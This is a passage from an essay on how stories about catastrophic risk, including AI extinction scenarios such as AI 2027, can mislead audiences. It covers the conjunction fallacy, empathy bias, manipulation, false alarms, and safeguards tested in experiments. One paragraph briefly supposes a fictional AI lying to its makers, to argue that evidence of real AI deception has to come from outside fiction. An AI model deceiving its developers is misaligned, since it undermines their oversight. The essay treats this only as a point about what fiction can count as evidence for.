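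A causal link seems to make the added detail persuasive. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. Novelists are skilled at supplying causal links, so their scenarios may be especially likely to produce this error.

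However, the earthquake may have reminded students of a cause of floods that the other group had forgotten, in which case 3.1% could be a reasonable estimate and 2.2% too low. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which was closer to the truth. A detailed story can therefore exploit the conjunction fallacy and still improve someone's estimate of the danger.

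Storytellers can also reply that they never meant the exact sequence, and most scenario writers do mean that something like it could happen. Suppose ten other routes lead to the same disaster, each with a 3% chance, and no two routes can happen together. The total probability of the disaster is then 47%, which is 17% for the original sequence plus 30% for the others. A sceptic who works out the 17% and stops worrying has also made a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make people overrate outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, compared with those that can happen in many unlikely ways. They consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way of judging its probability.

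Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later coauthored *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made a similar point about futurists in *Burdensome Details*: extra detail can make a forecast sound more plausible while making it less probable. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that fiction has a further problem, because a novelist can't write "I don't know". A forecaster can assign probabilities to several possible weapons, but a novelist has to choose which one the hero carries. Stories must also entertain, and Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that sudden human extinction would make a dull film even if it is much more probable than a war that human heroes win.

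Yudkowsky worries mainly that stories influence which questions people ask. Viewers may treat *The Matrix* like a historical case and start by asking whether AI will do what it does in the film, even though few of them believe that the film predicts the future. They then skip the work of deciding which possibilities deserve attention. Yudkowsky admits that he made a similar mistake when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

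These arguments count against using stories as evidence, but not against using them as illustrations. In their own book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general case first, then devote the middle part to an invented extinction scenario. Because the two are separate, a reader who doubts the scenario can still assess the general case.

### Favouring one person over many

Stories usually ask readers to care about a few characters, while most long-term risks threaten enormous numbers of people. The best-known experiments on this difference are about donations. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2006) paid 121 people at an American university $5 each to complete an unrelated survey, then invited them to give part of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of a little girl and read about her, while others read statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of the participants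 first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

| Average donation out of $5 | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Request about one girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Request with statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The gap in the first column is an example of the identifiable victim effect. The lesson almost removed the gap by making people less generous to the girl, and it did not clearly raise donations in response to the statistics. If this result is right, teaching audiences about their bias could reduce overall generosity without helping future generations.

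But the effect may not be real. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists one replication, by Maier et al. (2024), which found no sign of it. The original experiment found a gap of about d = 0.9, while the replication's confidence interval excludes anything much above d = 0.1, though Maier et al. changed some of the procedure. They also reanalysed 41 earlier results and, after allowing for publication bias, estimated that the average effect was almost exactly zero. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review in which researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the effect had also failed in field experiments.

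This failure leaves critics with less evidence that stories distort people's priorities, and campaigners with less evidence that the public ignores statistics. In experiments led by Tabi Ward, stories about individual victims of AI did raise concern more than statistics did, but participants rated their concern and did not give money.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a broader objection in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We tend to point it at people who are near us or like us. He would rather we rely on compassion, which is concern for others that does not require sharing their feelings, and on reasoning about how to do the most good. In an earlier essay, *The Baby in the Well* (2013), he made a similar argument about climate policy, saying that we can easily picture the people who lose their jobs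 when emissions limits close a business, while the future victims of warming are only statistics.

Bloom's argument has support beyond the identifiable victim effect. Andina and Sacco describe an experiment by Daniel Batson and others in which participants heard the story of a terminally ill girl waiting for treatment. They could move her to the top of the list at the expense of children in greater need, and about three-quarters of those whom the researchers had encouraged to pity her moved her up. Andina and Sacco also cite studies of brain activity and skin conductance in which people reacted less strongly to the pain of someone from another ethnic group.

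A storyteller could respond by focusing our empathy on future people. Andina and Sacco think this can work because they deny that distance in time is the main reason we feel so little for future generations. We mourn the dead and weep for fictional characters, so people don't have to exist now for us to feel for them. But future people lack an identity. The dead leave behind letters, photographs and people who remember them, and novelists give characters names and histories, but all we know about future generations is that they will probably exist. We also find it harder to feel for people who seem unlike us. Andina and Sacco call future generations "entities in search of an author" and recommend stories that give them recognisable features.

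Coleman and DeSteno's experiments are evidence against part of this argument. Mary had a name and a daily routine, yet participants felt less for her when she lived in 2047 than when she lived in 2022. So distance in time seems to matter even when the victim is a specific person, unless participants pictured the later Mary less clearly.

Invented identities also bring back Bloom's problem. Most people born in the next few decades will live in Asia and Africa. A Californian novelist who wants Californian readers to care may set the story in a future Los Angeles, and some of those readers may then support protecting Los Angeles. Andina and Sacco acknowledge that future people may not turn out as we imagine them, but do not say how to stop readers from caring only about the imagined ones. A writer could include characters from several countries, or remind readers at the end how many others share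 the main character's situation.

Some evidence supports a version of the second approach. The VU Amsterdam review found that "unit asking", in which fundraisers first ask donors to consider helping one person and then ask how many people they want to help, holds up when other researchers test it. Nobody seems to have tried this with future people. Hoes and Gilardi tested the fear that attention to the future distracts from present victims, and found no clear sign of it when Americans read headlines about extinction.

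### When persuasion becomes manipulation

According to Green and Brock, absorbed readers are less inclined to argue back. This is useful to campaigners but worrying for anyone who thinks people should change their minds for good reasons. Van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti (2016), in *Ethical Implications of Story Domain, Teller and Receiver for the Narrative Transportation*, raise this concern about stories that advertise alcohol, tobacco and credit cards. They argue that audiences do not notice a story is trying to persuade them, that their feelings make it harder to think critically, and that they may act as a result. Most researchers who questioned the same audience repeatedly found that the effects of stories declined, which casts doubt on the paper's further claim that these effects last while those of arguments fade.

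The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that we manipulate people when we try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions worse by our own standards, for example by making them afraid of something that we don't think is dangerous. By this definition, someone who sincerely tries to make another person as afraid as the facts warrant is not manipulating them. A broader definition that counted any influence through feelings as manipulation would include nearly all novels, sermons and funeral speeches.

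By this definition, a director who believes that AI could kill everyone can frighten an audience about it without manipulating them. But a director who shows global warming causing an ice age within a week, knowing that this is impossible, is manipulating the audience, even if the aim is to win support for a good climate policy. Other philosophers think that manipulation means hiding one's influence, so they would also object to a sincere drama if a campaign group had secretly paid for it.

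Noggle's definition also suggests a defence of emotional appeals, because fear can be insufficient as well as excessive. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and feels nothing is not more rational than someone who feels alarmed. Martha Nussbaum's judicious spectator likewise needs to feel with the people in a dispute to understand what is at stake for them. An emotional appeal is therefore defensible if the emotion fits the facts and people can still examine the reasons for it.

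Andina and Sacco defend appeals to emotion but advise against relying on fear, which the philosopher Hans Jonas had recommended. They think fear suits immediate threats better than complicated political problems, and that it makes no sense to fear for people who will live 300 years after us. This objection is weaker when the danger might arrive within a decade, as many people who warn about AI believe. In the Oxford study of articles about AI risk, the fearful article raised perceived risk the most, though readers found the hopeful one more credible.

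A sincere storyteller can still be wrong. In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Gregory Currie, a philosopher who worked on the British experiments with animal stories, accepts that we can learn from fiction but argues that its admirers have little evidence for their large claims about how much it teaches us. He also doubts that great writers have special expertise about the human mind. A novelist can make a character's choice feel inevitable without knowing whether real people would choose the same way, and readers can't easily tell whether they would.

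Currie's doubts apply more strongly to stories about AI. Readers can judge a human character against their long experience of people, but they have no experience of a machine far more intelligent than they are. When a fictional AI lies to its makers, readers can judge only whether the scene is convincing. Evidence on whether real systems deceive people has to come from outside the story, and a responsible storyteller would make it easy to find. Labeling the work as fiction is not enough, since readers in Appel and Richter's study absorbed false claims from a story they knew was invented.

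### Warnings that do not come true

A storyteller who describes one path to disaster will usually be wrong about that path. The five-step scenario with a 17% chance would fail to happen about five times in six, even if its author had estimated the probability of every step correctly. People who remember the story but not the probability may conclude that the author raised a false alarm. This risk is greater when a scenario gives a date, as *AI 2027* does in its title.

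Most of the research on false alarms is about weather. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. This suggests that people had stopped taking warnings seriously, though such areas may differ in other ways.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants who were told the probability of freezing were more likely to follow the advice and made better decisions.

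Warnings about extinction are harder to check than weather warnings. A town learns the next morning whether the roads froze, and a forecaster who is often right can earn back trust. If a warning about extinction is correct, nobody will be left to confirm it, so every such warning that people can look back on will seem to have been a false alarm. A warning can also seem false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Engineers spent years fixing computers before 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the millennium bug had been a hoax.

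Exaggeration can damage credibility even before a predicted date passes, as it did with the conservative reader in Schneider-Mayerson's survey who found *The Healer* overdone. No experiments appear to have tested whether people trust campaigners or scientists less after the events in a film don't happen. Audiences may forgive a novelist for being wrong more readily than a weather forecaster, because they never expected the novelist to be right. Organisations that present a story as a forecast can't count on the same tolerance.

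The weather experiment suggests that storytellers should say in advance how likely the events are. If a storyteller has publicly given a scenario a 17% chance and it doesn't happen, that is not evidence of bad judgement. Waiting until a danger is certain would prevent false alarms, but for some dangers the warning would then come too late to be useful.

### Which safeguards have been tested

Disclosing a story's purpose respects the audience but probably does little to protect them, since Green and Appel report that stories meet less resistance than other messages even when the purpose is obvious. This also means campaigners have little to lose by being honest about who paid for a film and why.

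Disclosing probabilities is more promising, but the wording matters. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read how much each of seven kinds of flea contributed to that total, such as 8% or 10%. On average, these people judged an infection less likely than those who had seen only the total. Most still gave answers near 58%, but a few gave very low ones. Some had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. Among participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answer, the list made no detectable difference. In further experiments, the researchers reduced the error, and sometimes removed it, by checking that people remembered the total, showing them a diagram and having them practise the arithmetic.

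A list of probabilities without a total could lead the audience of an AI scenario to underestimate or overestimate the risk. For example, averaging the chances of ten alternative routes to disaster could give 3% when the total is 30%, and averaging the chances of five steps that must all happen could give 70% when the chance of all five is 17%. It would be safer to state one overall figure prominently and add that other experts disagree. Nobody seems to have tested whether audiences retain such a figure after a two-hour drama.

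Rival scenarios should help because they show that the future can take more than one path. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) found that people who explain why one outcome might happen come to think it more likely, and that explaining an alternative as well reduces this bias. But the participants wrote explanations, which takes more thought than watching a film with two endings. The alternatives also have to differ on the points in dispute. *AI 2027* has two endings, but AI progresses very quickly in both, so readers do not see a future in which progress stalls.

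Researchers have tested evidence and discussion more often, with mixed results. In a further experiment by Small and colleagues, people gave less when statistics accompanied the little girl's story. That is bad for a fundraiser, but a campaigner who wants people to judge a danger accurately may accept a smaller immediate effect. Van Laer and colleagues pooled studies and found that the correlation between being absorbed in a story and being persuaded by it was 0.40 when people experienced the story alone and 0.28 when they experienced it in a group. They suggest that people are less willing to seem emotional around others. However, the studies used different stories, and in Rwanda a drama that people heard together seems to have changed what they were willing to say in public.

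Discussion also doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical. Soares's audience at Harvard spent 35 minutes on counterarguments, and its average estimate of the danger still rose. There was no comparison group that heard no counterarguments, so we can't tell whether they made the increase smaller. To act as a safeguard, discussion probably has to include someone who disagrees with the story.

The remaining safeguard is to test how long a story's effects last and what people come to believe from it before releasing it widely. Researchers have measured how long effects last for finished works, such as the episode of *Madam Secretary*. Testing beliefs is straightforward for claims about the present, such as how AI companies check their systems. Suppose that 20% of people would believe a particular false claim without seeing the film. If researchers surveyed about 300 people who had seen it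 and 300 who hadn't a month later, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% among those who had. If they found a rise, the director could change the scene.

Claims about the future are harder to check, because experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe. One workable standard is that the audience's estimate of the risk should match the storyteller's own. If a director thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and viewers leave thinking it is 60%, the film has misled them, even if the director is right. To meet this standard, the director would need to ask viewers for their estimates and be willing to make the film less frightening if they are too high. Nobody seems to have done this with a film or novel about a long-term risk.
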